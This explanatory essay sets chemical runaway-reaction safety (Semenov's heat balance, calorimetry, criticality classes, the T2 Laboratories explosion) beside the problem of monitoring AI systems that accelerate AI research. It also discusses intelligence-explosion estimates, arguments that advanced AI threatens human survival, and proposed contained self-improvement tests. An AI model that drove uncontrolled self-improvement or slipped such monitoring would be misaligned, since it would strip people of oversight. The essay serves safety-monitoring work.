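# Runaway Reaction Control in Chemical Engineering and What It Offers for Monitoring AI-Driven AI Research

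## What a runaway reaction is and how AI research resembles one

A runaway reaction is a heat-releasing chemical reaction that speeds up because it produces heat faster than its surroundings remove it. Almost all reactions go faster when they are warmer, so the heat speeds up the reaction, which then gives off more heat. This cycle dies out if the vessel is cooled well, but if it is cooled badly the reactor can burst. Chemical engineers prevent this with a settled sequence of tasks. They test the reaction, limit what can react, watch for early signs, set limits, install a shutdown, choose a safe way to stop, and review every later change.

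AI research also reinforces itself. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research that produces better systems, which then do more of the research. People monitoring this cycle in companies or governments have few established methods to draw on, while chemical engineers have many. Whether those methods would work on AI research depends on how similar the two processes are.

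### Heat production against heat removal

The speed of a reaction follows the Arrhenius law, after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius:

k = A · exp(−E / RT)

Here k is the rate constant, T the absolute temperature in kelvin, R the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and A a constant of the particular reaction. E is the activation energy, roughly the energy that colliding molecules need in order to react. The higher it is, the more steeply the rate rises with temperature. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a booklet from the safety commission of the Swiss chemical industry, gives the rule of thumb that a 10 K rise in temperature doubles or triples the rate. At 350 K (77 °C), that corresponds to activation energies of about 73 to 115 kJ/mol.

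Cooling follows a much flatter law. A coolant flows through a jacket around the vessel, and heat passes through the wall in proportion to the temperature difference across it. The two sides of the balance are then

heat production = B · exp(−E / RT)

heat removal = U · S · (T − Tc)

where B gathers up the amount of mixture, its concentration and its heat of reaction, U is the ease with which heat crosses the wall, S is the wall's area and Tc is the temperature of the coolant. Production climbs exponentially and removal climbs in a straight line. The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov built a theory of ignition on this mismatch from 1928 onwards. A mixture has no ignition temperature of its own, as Semenov (1956), in *Some problems relating to chain reactions and to the theory of combustion*, pointed out against earlier authorities, because the heat loss through the vessel walls helps to determine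 it.

Semenov's balance is easiest to see on a graph of heat per second against temperature. Heat production is a curve that bends upwards. Heat removal is a straight line that starts from zero at the coolant temperature. With good cooling, the line crosses the curve twice.

The lower crossing is stable. If the mixture warms slightly above it, heat removal exceeds heat production and the temperature falls back; if the mixture cools slightly, production exceeds removal and the temperature rises again. The upper crossing is unstable. Slight warming there makes production exceed removal, by a margin that grows with every further degree, while slight cooling causes the temperature to fall to the lower crossing.

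Warmer coolant shifts the line to the right, and dirt building up on the wall flattens it. Either change moves the two crossings towards each other until the line and curve only touch. Beyond that point, heat production exceeds removal at every temperature, so the mixture cannot settle at a steady temperature. A reactor running close to this point can therefore run away after a small change in coolant temperature, wall area or heat transfer, according to *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, a set of training slides for chemical engineers (Salim and Sharratt, 2019).

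Plants mostly don't run at the lower crossing, because the reaction there is too slow to be profitable. According to ESCIS, operators normally run at the upper crossing and let a controller hold the temperature by constantly adjusting the jacket or the feed. This is sound as long as the controller works and has cooling to spare. If either condition fails, the reactor immediately becomes unstable, so engineers want to know beforehand the worst-case temperature, which is the highest the intended reaction can then reach.

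### The ten-degree margin

The point of contact also yields a number. Where the line touches the curve, production equals removal and the two slopes are equal as well. The slope of the production curve is production multiplied by E/RT², and the slope of the line is U · S. Dividing the first equality by the second leaves

T − Tc = RT² / E

Engineers call this the critical temperature difference. For a reaction with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol in a reactor at 350 K, RT²/E is 8.314 × 350² / 100,000, or about 10 K. By the Arrhenius law, a 10 K rise from there multiplies the reaction rate by about 2.6.

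A reactor without active control is stable only while it is less than RT²/E hotter than its coolant. Salim and Sharratt describe RT²/E as the minimum difference needed for stable operation, but the algebra shows that it is the maximum. This is counterintuitive, since very cold coolant sounds safe. The table shows the effect of a 1 K rise on reactors that are all in balance at 350 K but have walls of different quality.

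| Coolant temperature | Gap between reactor and coolant | Increase in heat removal | Increase in heat production | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 345 K | 5 K | 20% | 10% | temperature falls back |
| 340 K | 10 K | 10% | 10% | the limit |
| 330 K | 20 K | 5% | 10% | temperature keeps rising |
| 310 K | 40 K | 2.5% | 10% | temperature keeps rising |

A wide gap means that the wall transfers heat poorly, so widening the gap by one degree removes little extra heat. The same quantity also applies to the storage of unstable chemicals. *Thermal Hazard Evaluation of Tert-Butyl Peroxy-3,5,5-trimethylhexanoate (TBPTMH) Mixed with Acid-Alkali*, a study of an organic peroxide, calculates the highest safe temperature for a package's surroundings by subtracting RT²/E from the temperature at which its contents pass the point of no return.

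The condition can also be expressed as a single number, the Semenov number ψ, which is the heat the mixture produces at wall temperature divided by the heat the wall removes when the mixture is RT²/E hotter than the wall. A well-stirred mixture explodes when ψ exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37 (Cartwright 2020, *Thermo-kinetic explosions*). This limit follows from measuring the temperature rise θ in units of RT²/E, so that heat production is close to ψ · exp(θ) and heat removal is θ. The two curves touch at θ = 1, which requires ψ = 1/e. An unstirred mass is more prone to explode because heat must first travel through the material to reach the wall. Semenov's student David Frank-Kamenetskii worked out separate limits for that case, which depend on the shape of the container.

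Larger vessels are also harder to cool, because heat production grows with the volume of the mixture and heat removal only with the area of the wall. A vessel twice as wide and twice as tall produces eight times the heat but has only four times the surface to lose it through. ESCIS describes a plant where a technical problem stopped the emptying of a reactor on a Friday evening. The staff left 2,600 kg of melted product in it over the weekend, unstirred. They knew from laboratory tests that the product would decompose at about 1% a day at 90 °C, and accepted the loss. But the laboratory sample had stayed at constant temperature, while almost no heat could escape from the middle of the 2,600 kg in the reactor. On Sunday evening the reactor burst and its cover went through the roof. The heating was slow for most of those two days, and ESCIS judges that a temperature alarm could have caught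 it early.

### Where the simple balance fails

Semenov's theory models only the temperature and treats the reactant as inexhaustible. Ball and Gray (2012), in *Thermal instability and runaway criteria*, showed that this can hide dangerous temperature swings. They took a published model of a continuous reactor making nitroglycerine, which other researchers had declared safe based on a steady heat balance, and computed how it behaves over time. At a feed of 14 litres a minute, the reactor stays steady at 281 K. If an operator then lowers the coolant temperature below 257 K, which seems cautious, the reactor temperature begins to swing up and down, in some conditions with dangerously high peaks. A steady heat balance cannot reveal these swings. For Ball and Gray, the first question about any such process is whether a small disturbance will grow or die away.

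*A prototype system for the hydrothermal oxidation of feces*, which applies Semenov's theory to a waste-treatment reactor, notes that the theory approximates many real systems well even where some of its assumptions fail. That seems right for a closed vessel early in a runaway, when little of the reactant has been consumed, but the approximation is hard to justify in a plant with continuous feed.

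How violent a runaway becomes depends on how steeply heat production rises with temperature. *Safe Curing Limits of Thick Composite Shells* (2026) examines resins that give off heat as they harden. Past the limit, a resin whose reaction rate depends only weakly on temperature reaches a somewhat higher peak, which keeps rising as the limit is exceeded further, so an observer has a visible trend to follow. When the dependence is strong, a long quiet period comes before a rapid jump, and the observer sees almost nothing until late.

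### The feedback loops in AI research

A research team at an AI laboratory forms an idea for a better model, writes code to try it, runs experiments on the company's computers, reads the results and starts again. AI systems have most clearly taken over the coding. They also contribute to the other steps, but how much this speeds up the whole process has to be measured. The improved model then helps with the next round of work, which closes the loop.

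*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. They differ in what AI improves and how long one improvement takes to contribute to the next. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop operating alone, once AI does all the relevant work. "Effective compute" means computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it.

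| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to grow in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | training algorithms, data, later refinements of a model | about three months to train a new leading model | about 50% | about 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | the design of chips and of the equipment that makes them | many months to refit factories and print chips | about 65% | about 6 factors of ten |
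| Chip production | the number of chips, through robots that build and run factories | years to build a factory | about 80% | about 5 factors of ten on Earth |

Forethought expects the loops to start in this order and their effects to add up. It gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of producing acceleration, and all three loops together a 90% chance. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict. The software loop matters most for monitoring because it has the shortest delays, needs no factories, and runs inside a small number of companies that already control their own workflows.

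In AI research, the counterpart to Semenov's threshold is based on how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1, because the improved AI can supply the next doubling of effort in less time than the last one took. If the ratio is below 1, each doubling takes longer. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

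Under the simplifying assumption that AI does all the research and no other constraint, such as a shortage of computers for experiments, slows it down, a value of 1.2, the central estimate, means that each doubling of effort takes 13% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, the next takes a quarter as long as the first. At 0.4, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. At 3.6, each takes about a sixth of the time, and the process is over almost as soon as it starts. The central estimate is mild by chemical standards. In the worked case above, a 1% rise in absolute temperature speeds up the reaction by about 40%, whereas 1% more research effort would yield 1.2% better software. The comparison is loose because temperature and research effort are different kinds of quantity. Still, a loop near the central estimate should look more like the slowly hardening resin than like the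 sudden jump, though nobody can say with confidence that the AI research loop is near that estimate.

Ball and Gray's question also applies here. Suppose a lucky discovery puts a laboratory 10% ahead of where it would have been. Later rounds of research increase that percentage lead if the ratio is above 1 and reduce it if the ratio is below 1.

The analogy is weakest for cooling. A jacket of cold water removes heat that the reaction has already produced. AI research slows down when easy ideas run out, and also because experiments need computing power, training takes months, and people have to check results. These limit how fast capability grows but don't remove capability that already exists, and a laboratory that stops training new models still has the ones it trained. So AI research has no obvious equivalent of the lower crossing, a state to which the system returns by itself after a disturbance.

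Feedback is slower in AI research, however, than in a chemical reaction. Heat speeds up a reaction at once, whereas an algorithmic improvement that needs a new training run takes about three months to start contributing to research. Refinements to an existing model take effect much sooner, some within days or weeks, and Forethought expects companies in a hurry to pursue those first.

### Who has made the comparison before

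In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The passage, which Forethought quotes, describes a feedback loop but includes no cooling term or threshold, so the word "explosion" is closer to a metaphor than to Semenov's theory.

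Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, make a much more detailed comparison with a nuclear reactor. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the first sustained nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi ran under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in December 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, the pile is only warm. Fermi raised the ratio between successive generations to 1.0006, and the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. If the ratio had risen by another 0.65%, the growth would have become far too fast for anyone to control.

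In a branched chain reaction, reactive fragments of molecules multiply much as neutrons do in a nuclear one. Semenov remarked in his Nobel lecture that the same sharp limits appeared when physicists discovered nuclear chain reactions. A branched chain reaction can explode even if the vessel carries off all the heat, so a thermometer would be the wrong instrument to rely on. Researchers could make a similar mistake in monitoring AI-driven AI research, where they have yet to agree on what to measure.

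Yudkowsky and Soares draw two lessons. The first is that the useful region and the lethal region may lie side by side, as operators who run chemical reactors at the upper crossing would recognise. The second is that Fermi's knowledge prevented a disaster, since the pile had hardly any of the usual safety measures. He had predicted the doubling and knew where to stop. They argue that nobody understands AI nearly so well, and that inspectors and rulebooks cannot make up for that. To the objection that every self-feeding process hits a limit somewhere, they reply that the limit may be far too high to help. Forethought's uncertain guess of twelve orders of magnitude for software supports this reply.

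Their second lesson is too strong as a general rule. The ESCIS accidents happened to companies that understood their chemistry quite well, and in the weekend case an ordinary alarm could have made up for a wrong assumption. An engineer who understands the chemistry knows where to put the alarm. Alarms may still help people who understand less, although they will have more trouble placing them.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection in a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson warned that it is easy to invent an abstraction that seems to fit an unfamiliar case. Before anyone relies on it there, it should prove useful on familiar cases that people can check. Many things help to improve themselves without growing explosively. One of Hanson's examples was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose group built computer tools partly to build better tools, but did not pull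 far ahead of the rest of the world.

Within physics, the heat balance does well on Hanson's test. The encyclopedia entry *Semenov, Nikolaî Nikolaevich* traces his theory of ignition to earlier work on how electrical insulators overheat and break down. *Theory of deflagration and fronts of tunneling in molecular magnets* (2012) uses the same equation, production minus cooling, for crystals that release magnetic energy as heat, and there too large specimens are more prone to runaway than small ones. In each case physicists could write down and measure both sides of the balance. For AI research, the estimate for one side spans a factor of nine, and the other side may not exist, so the balance as a whole does not carry over. Individual practices still might, since many need much less than the full theory.

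### Four questions for each practice

A practice from chemical engineering deserves a place in the monitoring of AI research if it passes four questions.

1. Does it rest on a feature that AI research shares? A practice that depends only on self-acceleration has a fair chance. One that depends on a cold wall, or on a known activation energy, needs a substitute for the missing part.

2. Can someone measure the quantity? Even temperature is harder than it sounds. In one ESCIS case the stirrer hung above the liquid, so that the contents of a reactor lay in unmixed layers. The sensor in the lower half correctly showed a low temperature, the control system responded by opening the steam fully, and the reactants heated up until they mixed and the cover ruptured. AI research has no thermometer at all, only indirect signs of how fast it is moving.

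3. Does it leave time to act? Two minutes per doubling was enough for Fermi to have a control rod pushed back in. A warning about AI research has to arrive, and someone has to believe it, before the next improved model is doing the work.

4. Can anyone act on it? In another of the ESCIS accidents a feed fault left a vessel full of acrylic acid with too little of the substance that starts its polymerisation, and a small further dose then set off the whole mass. The bursting plates and safety valves opened as designed, and the mixture still forced its way out through the gaskets. Once such a reaction has begun, ESCIS remarks, nothing can halt it. The equivalent in AI research is an alarm that reaches people who have neither the authority nor the technical means to slow the work down.

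## Testing a reaction for its worst case

Before they build a plant, chemical engineers try to find out how hot a runaway reaction could get and how much time people would have to stop it. Running an unknown reaction at full size would be too dangerous, so they test small amounts and calculate the rest. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014), a leaflet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warns that no standard procedure fits every reaction. But engineers usually start with a literature search, then run a screening test on a few milligrams, then run larger tests that let almost no heat escape, and finally calculate what would happen if the cooling failed.

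### Literature and screening

A chemist first searches the published literature and estimates the heat of reaction from bond energies. Some groups of atoms, such as peroxides and nitro groups, are warning signs. HSE's *Reaction / Product testing* treats this stage as a useful start but not a substitute for tests.

The most common screening test is differential scanning calorimetry (DSC). It uses only a few milligrams of the mixture, so even an explosive can do little harm. A technician seals the sample in a small crucible and heats it at a steady rate, often to about 400 °C, beside an empty crucible. The instrument records the difference in heat flow between the two. A peak means the sample is giving off heat, and the area under the peak is the energy released.

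The start of the peak is easy to misread because it marks only the temperature at which the instrument first detects heat. A slow decomposition may be under way far below that temperature. In a large vessel its heat builds up, as it did in the 2,600 kg that burst a reactor after a weekend. *"High-phi-factor" calorimetry for safety analysis* (Zogg and Moschen, 2025) lists further weaknesses of the test. A few milligrams may not represent the bulk material, volatile liquids and suspensions are hard to load, the crucible's surface may speed up the reaction, and the test gives no information about pressure.

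The crucible also soaks up most of the heat. Engineers describe this with the phi factor:

φ = 1 + (mass × heat capacity of container) / (mass × heat capacity of sample)

The sample's measured temperature rise is the true rise divided by φ. Zogg and Moschen compare containers for a reaction that would heat itself by 250 K if no heat escaped.

| Container | Amount of mixture | φ | Temperature rise |
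|---|---|---|---|
| DSC crucible | 5 mg | 59 | about 4 K |
| Thin-walled test cell | 80 g | 1.1 | about 230 K |
| 16 m³ plant vessel | 16 tonnes | 1.1 | about 230 K |

DSC still measures the energy correctly because it records heat flow rather than temperature rise. But the sample never runs away, so the test doesn't show what a runaway would look like.

### Tests without heat loss

Adiabatic tests, in which almost no heat escapes, fill that gap. An accelerating rate calorimeter (ARC) heats a few grams of the sample in a small metal sphere by a few degrees, waits, and checks whether the sample keeps warming by itself. If it warms faster than a threshold, usually 0.02 °C a minute, heaters keep the surroundings at the same temperature as the sample, so that it behaves like the middle of a large vessel.

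The ARC's sphere must be thick enough to hold the pressure, so it still absorbs much of the heat. Two larger instruments, the VSP2 (Vent Sizing Package 2) and the APTAC (automatic pressure tracking adiabatic calorimeter), use a thin-walled cell inside a strong outer vessel. They raise the gas pressure outside the cell to match the pressure inside, so the thin wall carries little of the load.

*Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (Sheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applied the whole sequence of tests to one step in making a herbicide. DSC placed all four raw materials in the lowest risk class, but in the ARC their mixture released heat in five stages between 30 and 350 °C. The largest stage began at 156 °C, so a test that stopped at 150 °C would have missed more than nine-tenths of the energy.

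When a test detects no heat, the result applies only to the temperatures tested. Sheng and colleagues detected no heat from their alkaline wash solution up to 350 °C, but they subtracted a fixed margin of 100 °C and considered it stable only up to 250 °C. The margin allows for reactions too slow for the test to detect.

### If the cooling fails

Engineers use the test results to work out what would happen in one accident scenario, in which the cooling stops and the reactor holds all its heat. The remaining reactants then react and raise the temperature. At the higher temperature a different reaction may begin, usually the decomposition of the product or the solvent, and it may release far more energy than the intended one.

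Three quantities describe this scenario. The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would heat up if it reacted completely and lost no heat:

ΔTad = Q / cp

where Q is the heat released per kilogram and cp the heat capacity. The worst-case temperature, which engineers call MTSR (maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction), depends on how much of that rise is still to come when the cooling fails:

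MTSR = Tp + Xac · ΔTad

Tp is the process temperature and Xac the accumulation, meaning the fraction of reactant in the vessel that has not yet reacted. It is 1 if operators load everything at the start, and feeding one reactant gradually keeps it lower. The time to maximum rate, TMRad, is the time from a given temperature to the peak of a runaway when no heat is lost:

TMRad = cp · R · T² / (q · E)

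Here q is the heat the decomposition releases per second and per kilogram at the starting temperature T, and E is its activation energy.

The last formula contains RT²/E, the critical temperature difference from the heat balance. TMRad is the time the mixture would take to warm by that amount if it kept to its initial rate. It doesn't keep to that rate, because heat production grows by a factor of about e, or 2.7, over the same interval. If θ is the temperature rise in units of RT²/E, the time taken to reach it is

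t = TMRad · (1 − exp(−θ))

so the first unit of warming uses up 63% of the available time, and all the rest of the runaway happens in the remaining 37%. The derivation assumes that the mixture uses up little of its reactant along the way, which usually makes the estimate somewhat too short and therefore cautious.

Suppose a reaction releases 200 kJ/kg in a mixture with a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K). The adiabatic temperature rise is 200 / 2 = 100 K. If the process runs at 80 °C and operators load everything at once, the worst-case temperature is 180 °C. Suppose also that the product decomposes, giving off 0.275 W/kg at 105 °C, with an activation energy of 100 kJ/mol. The Arrhenius law then gives the decomposition rate at any other temperature.

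| Starting temperature | Heat from decomposition | Time to maximum rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0.03 W/kg | about 8 days |
| 105 °C | 0.275 W/kg | 24 hours |
| 140 °C | 4 W/kg | about 2 hours |
| 180 °C | 53 W/kg | about 11 minutes |

At the normal process temperature the decomposition is harmless because a batch finishes long before the eight days are up. After a cooling failure, operators have about 11 minutes, and for roughly the first seven the temperature rises only 17 K above 180 °C.

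In this example, a screening test can miss a decomposition that is already under way. At 105 °C the mixture warms itself by 0.008 °C a minute, which is below the ARC's threshold. A fast DSC scan often detects heat only above about 10 W/kg, which this mixture would not reach until about 153 °C. An engineer who thought decomposition started at 153 °C might consider 130 °C safe, but at 130 °C the mixture would run away in less than four hours without cooling.

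The activation energy matters as much as the rate. If it were 120 kJ/mol instead of 100, the 11 minutes would shrink to three, and at 80 kJ/mol they would grow to 38. Zogg and Moschen warn that a low activation energy is not the cautious assumption. They are right when the engineer extrapolates to temperatures above the measured one, as here, but a low value is the cautious choice when extrapolating from a high temperature down to storage conditions.

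### Stoessel's five classes

The process-safety engineer Francis Stoessel condensed all this into a scheme that plant managers could use. His lecture *Criticality Classes as a Tool for Assessment and Design* (Stoessel, 2020) quotes a typical line from safety reports before 1992: a decomposition with an energy of 500 J/g releases 10 W/kg at 150 °C. Few people running a plant could tell from this whether they were in danger. Stoessel reworded it to say that the decomposition can heat the mixture by 250 °C and, starting from 150 °C, leads to a severe explosion in less than an hour.

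The scheme first rates severity by how much energy the reaction could release. An adiabatic temperature rise below 50 K, with no build-up of pressure, counts as low severity, and the assessment stops there. A rise above 200 K counts as high severity. The scheme then rates the probability of a runaway by the time to the maximum rate. Twenty-four hours or more counts as low probability, because people will probably notice the failure and repair it, and eight hours or less counts as high.

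Four temperatures then determine the class: the process temperature, the worst-case temperature, TD24 and MTT. TD24 is the temperature from which a decomposition would take 24 hours to reach its maximum rate. MTT is the highest temperature the equipment allows for technical reasons, such as the boiling point in an open vessel or the temperature at which a relief valve opens.

| Class | Order of temperatures above the process temperature | After a cooling failure |
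|---|---|---|
| 1 | MTSR, MTT, TD24 | no boiling and no decomposition |
| 2 | MTSR, TD24, MTT | no decomposition unless the mixture stays hot for a long time |
| 3 | MTT, MTSR, TD24 | the mixture boils or vents, but does not decompose |
| 4 | MTT, TD24, MTSR | boiling or venting may hold the temperature below decomposition |
| 5 | TD24, then MTSR and MTT in either order | decomposition starts before boiling or venting can prevent it |

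Classes 1 and 2 need no special measures. In classes 3 and 4, boiling can act as a safety barrier because evaporation removes heat, but someone has to check that the equipment can handle the vapour. Stoessel, Nanchen and Tran-Van conclude in *Criticality Classes for Physical Unit Operations* (2025) that a class 5 process or its conditions must change. The worked example, with a TD24 of 105 °C and an MTSR of 180 °C, is in class 4 if its solvent boils at 95 °C, but in class 5 if the solvent is toluene, which boils at 111 °C.

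Stoessel describes a class 3 reaction in 2,500 kg of acetone mixture at 40 °C. At most 30% of the reactant is unreacted at any time and the full adiabatic rise is 135 K, so the worst case after a cooling failure is 81 °C. That is above acetone's boiling point of 56 °C but below the TD24 of 130 °C. At the boiling point the reaction would release 200 kW of heat, and the condenser can remove 250 kW, so boiling would hold the temperature, provided that the condenser doesn't rely on the cooling water that has just failed. If the vapour escaped, about 200 kg of acetone could form a flammable cloud of nearly 5,900 m³.

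The class depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about accumulation. Sheng and colleagues rated the dilution of their acid mixture with water as class 5, with a worst-case temperature of 227 °C against a TD24 of 38 °C. That worst case is the process temperature plus the entire adiabatic rise, which assumes that everything was added at once. The rating therefore describes what happens if operators lose control of the rate of addition. The team measured little accumulation and considers a runaway unlikely as long as operators control that rate.

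### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a company of 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive called MCMT. Its two owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had not worked with reactive processes before. In the first step of the process, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound in a solvent, diglyme, and gave off hydrogen and heat. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by federal accident investigators at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, describes what followed.

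The owners took the chemistry from old patents, which describe how to make a substance but seldom mention its hazards. Investigators later found nothing published on the reactivity hazards of making MCMT. A 1960 patent did suggest, however, that sodium reacts with diglyme slightly above the temperature at which T2 ran its process.

Between 2000 and 2001 the chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor to establish the chemistry and improve the yield. None went above 380 °F (193 °C), and the chemist saw no extreme heat. A second, much more energetic reaction, between the sodium and the diglyme, starts above 390 °F (199 °C), so none of the batches got hot enough to reveal it. If the chemist had subtracted the safety margin that Sheng and colleagues use, the tests would have supported operation only up to about 93 °C, whereas T2 ran the step at about 177 °C.

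The glass reactor also needed occasional heating but no cooling. The production reactor held 2,450 gallons, or about 9,300 litres. If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one had roughly a twentieth as much wall area per litre of mixture, so a reaction that needed warming in the laboratory could easily overheat in the plant.

It did so in the first full-scale batch, in January 2004. T2 responded by adding cooling to the first step. Batch 5 ran away, and batch 10 also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so nobody could isolate the cause. After batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors that production had started successfully. A design consultant had said T2 needed a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of what could go wrong, but investigators found no sign that T2 did one. In July 2005, at batch 42, the company raised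 the batch size by a third, again without any recorded analysis.

On 19 December 2007 T2 was making batch 175. The operator probably turned on the cooling at about 360 °F, as the procedure required, but the temperature kept rising. The cooling depended on a single supply of city water with no backup ready, so a blocked pipe or a faulty valve would have been enough to disable it. At 1:23 pm a worker telephoned the owners about a cooling problem. They drove back to the plant, and the chemical engineer went to help in the control room. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the chemical engineer and three other employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses.

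The investigators also nearly missed the full danger in their own tests. They began with small samples in open cells, where evaporating solvent cooled the rest of the sample. These tests showed two successive releases of heat but not how violent they could be. In the larger VSP2, two runs of the T2 recipe in open cells peaked at 97 and 78 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). In sealed cells, the pressure reached 1,512 and 1,788 psig, and the cells burst. During the second reaction, the temperature rose by up to 1,300 °C a minute and the pressure by up to 32,000 psi a minute.

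T2's reactor had a relief disc, a plate that bursts at a set pressure to let the contents out. Employees said it was set at 400 psig, and T2 had sized it for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. At the measured rate, the pressure would climb from 400 psig to the reactor's rated limit of 600 psig in less than half a second. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that a disc of any size set at 400 psig would probably have failed once the second reaction began. The same four-inch disc set at 75 psig would probably have worked, because it would have opened during the first reaction and let the solvent boil off, carrying away heat and reactants before the second reaction could start. T2 could have learned this from sealed-cell tests before it bought the reactor.

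A similar accident happened at MFG Chemical in Georgia. The company had tested a reaction in the laboratory for yield and cost, and then in three 30-gallon batches. In 2004 it made its first 4,000-gallon batch with a different recipe. The tests had not revealed a further decomposition that releases a great deal of heat, and the resulting toxic cloud sent 154 people to hospital.

### A comparable test for AI research

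A true counterpart to this test would let AI systems improve AI systems in isolation until progress stopped or ran away, which nobody can do safely. The chemical test uses a few grams of mixture, which react fully inside a steel vessel of known strength. By contrast, AI research might, on Forethought's rough guess, have twelve orders of magnitude of progress left, and no one knows how to verify that containment would hold the resulting systems.

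A smaller experiment is feasible. A laboratory could give a model a fixed amount of computing power on isolated machines, have it improve a small AI system, and let the improved system do the next round. The laboratory would then measure whether each round gains more than the last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that greater use of AI in research doesn't by itself demonstrate a self-sustaining process, and that a better component doesn't necessarily make the whole system better at research. An accelerating rate calorimeter (ARC) tests whether a reaction sustains itself by pausing its heater and checking whether the sample keeps getting hotter. In the equivalent test for AI research, people would stop contributing for a few rounds to see whether progress continues.

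*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number that such an experiment might estimate. It compares the gain that AI feeds back into research with the rate at which further discoveries become harder. In the paper's model, self-amplifying improvement begins at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence, much as Semenov's mixtures have no ignition temperature of their own. An estimate would apply only to the systems tested and could be out of date by the next AI model.

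Size is also a problem, and a worse one than in chemistry, where an engineer can calculate how much harder a bigger vessel is to cool. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to evidence that progress in AI algorithms has so far mostly benefited large training runs. In an extreme version of this, a better algorithm raises capability only if the laboratory has enough computing power to exploit it, so a loop could die out in a small test but keep going at full size. But an AI system confined to a fixed budget might instead discover methods that suit small training runs. The test would then measure a different process from the one in the laboratory, and could make the loop look more self-sustaining than it would be at full size.

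If people must check every result and experiments wait in a queue for computers, these delays absorb most of the speed-up from AI, much as a crucible absorbs heat from a reaction. A chemist who measures a 4 K rise in a crucible can multiply it by 59 to correct for the lost heat, because the masses are known. Nobody has such a factor for a research team, and removing one bottleneck, for example by letting AI systems check the results, could speed up research much more than earlier measurements suggested.

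Some contributions to AI research may be beyond weaker models, such as judging which questions are worth months of computing time. If so, tests on those models would give a laboratory nothing to extrapolate from, however often it repeated them. This resembles T2's second reaction, which is the hardest part to reproduce. A chemist can easily heat a gram of mixture well past the planned temperature, but an AI laboratory that wants to test a higher level of capability has to build a model that has it.

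An AI laboratory can still limit the quantity it tests. Before a new model joins the main research effort, the laboratory could run a few copies on a small, isolated budget and treat the result as valid for that model only. This would not show what happens with thousands of copies, but it would test the model before wider use, as a chemist tests a small sample before filling a reactor. A safety margin like the 100 °C deduction is further off, because it needs a scale to subtract from. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls recursive improvement poorly understood and asks researchers to measure each mechanism separately and establish how it scales, which would be a first step towards an equivalent of activation energy. For now, the most direct evidence comes from the equivalent of measuring a full-size reactor while it runs, which is assessing laboratories already at work, as the independent evaluator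 METR did with Anthropic in November 2026.

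## Measuring how strongly AI speeds up AI research

METR's assessment estimated how much faster Anthropic's models improve than they used to. An engineer assessing a reaction would first ask whether it sustains itself. Even if AI doubled the pace of a laboratory's research, that pace could later fall, because each discovery tends to be harder than the last. Distinguishing a temporary speedup from a self-sustaining one requires a model of what speeds research up and what slows it down.

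### The condition for self-acceleration

Let A stand for software capability, meaning how much a laboratory gets out of a given amount of computing power thanks to better algorithms and training methods. If the computing power stays fixed, economists commonly write

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

where L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ expresses how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice the labour gives twice the progress. The true value is probably lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same computers. At λ = 0.5, twice the labour gives only 41% more progress. The exponent β expresses how quickly good ideas become harder to find. At β = 0.5, the same team progresses 29% more slowly each time A doubles.

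While people supply the labour, growth slows down unless the laboratory keeps hiring. If AI supplies it, labour grows along with A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. Putting A in place of L leaves

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

So growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually state this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1. Forethought puts r at about 1.2.

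The ratio determines whether successive doublings of A get faster or slower, and the difference λ − β determines by how much. If the difference is +0.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before (a factor of 2^(−0.1), or 0.93). If it is −0.1, each takes about 7% more. The table extends this to 40 doublings, or roughly twelve factors of ten, which is how much improvement Forethought guesses is left in software.

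| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Pace after ten doublings | Time for 40 doublings, if the first takes one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 19% less time | 8 times the initial pace | 5 units |
| +0.1 | 7% less time | twice the initial pace | 14 units |
| 0 | the same time | unchanged | 40 units |
| −0.1 | 7% more time | half the initial pace | 209 units |

Two research processes with the same r can therefore speed up at quite different rates. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is also 1.2, but each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last.

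### Comparison with Semenov's curves

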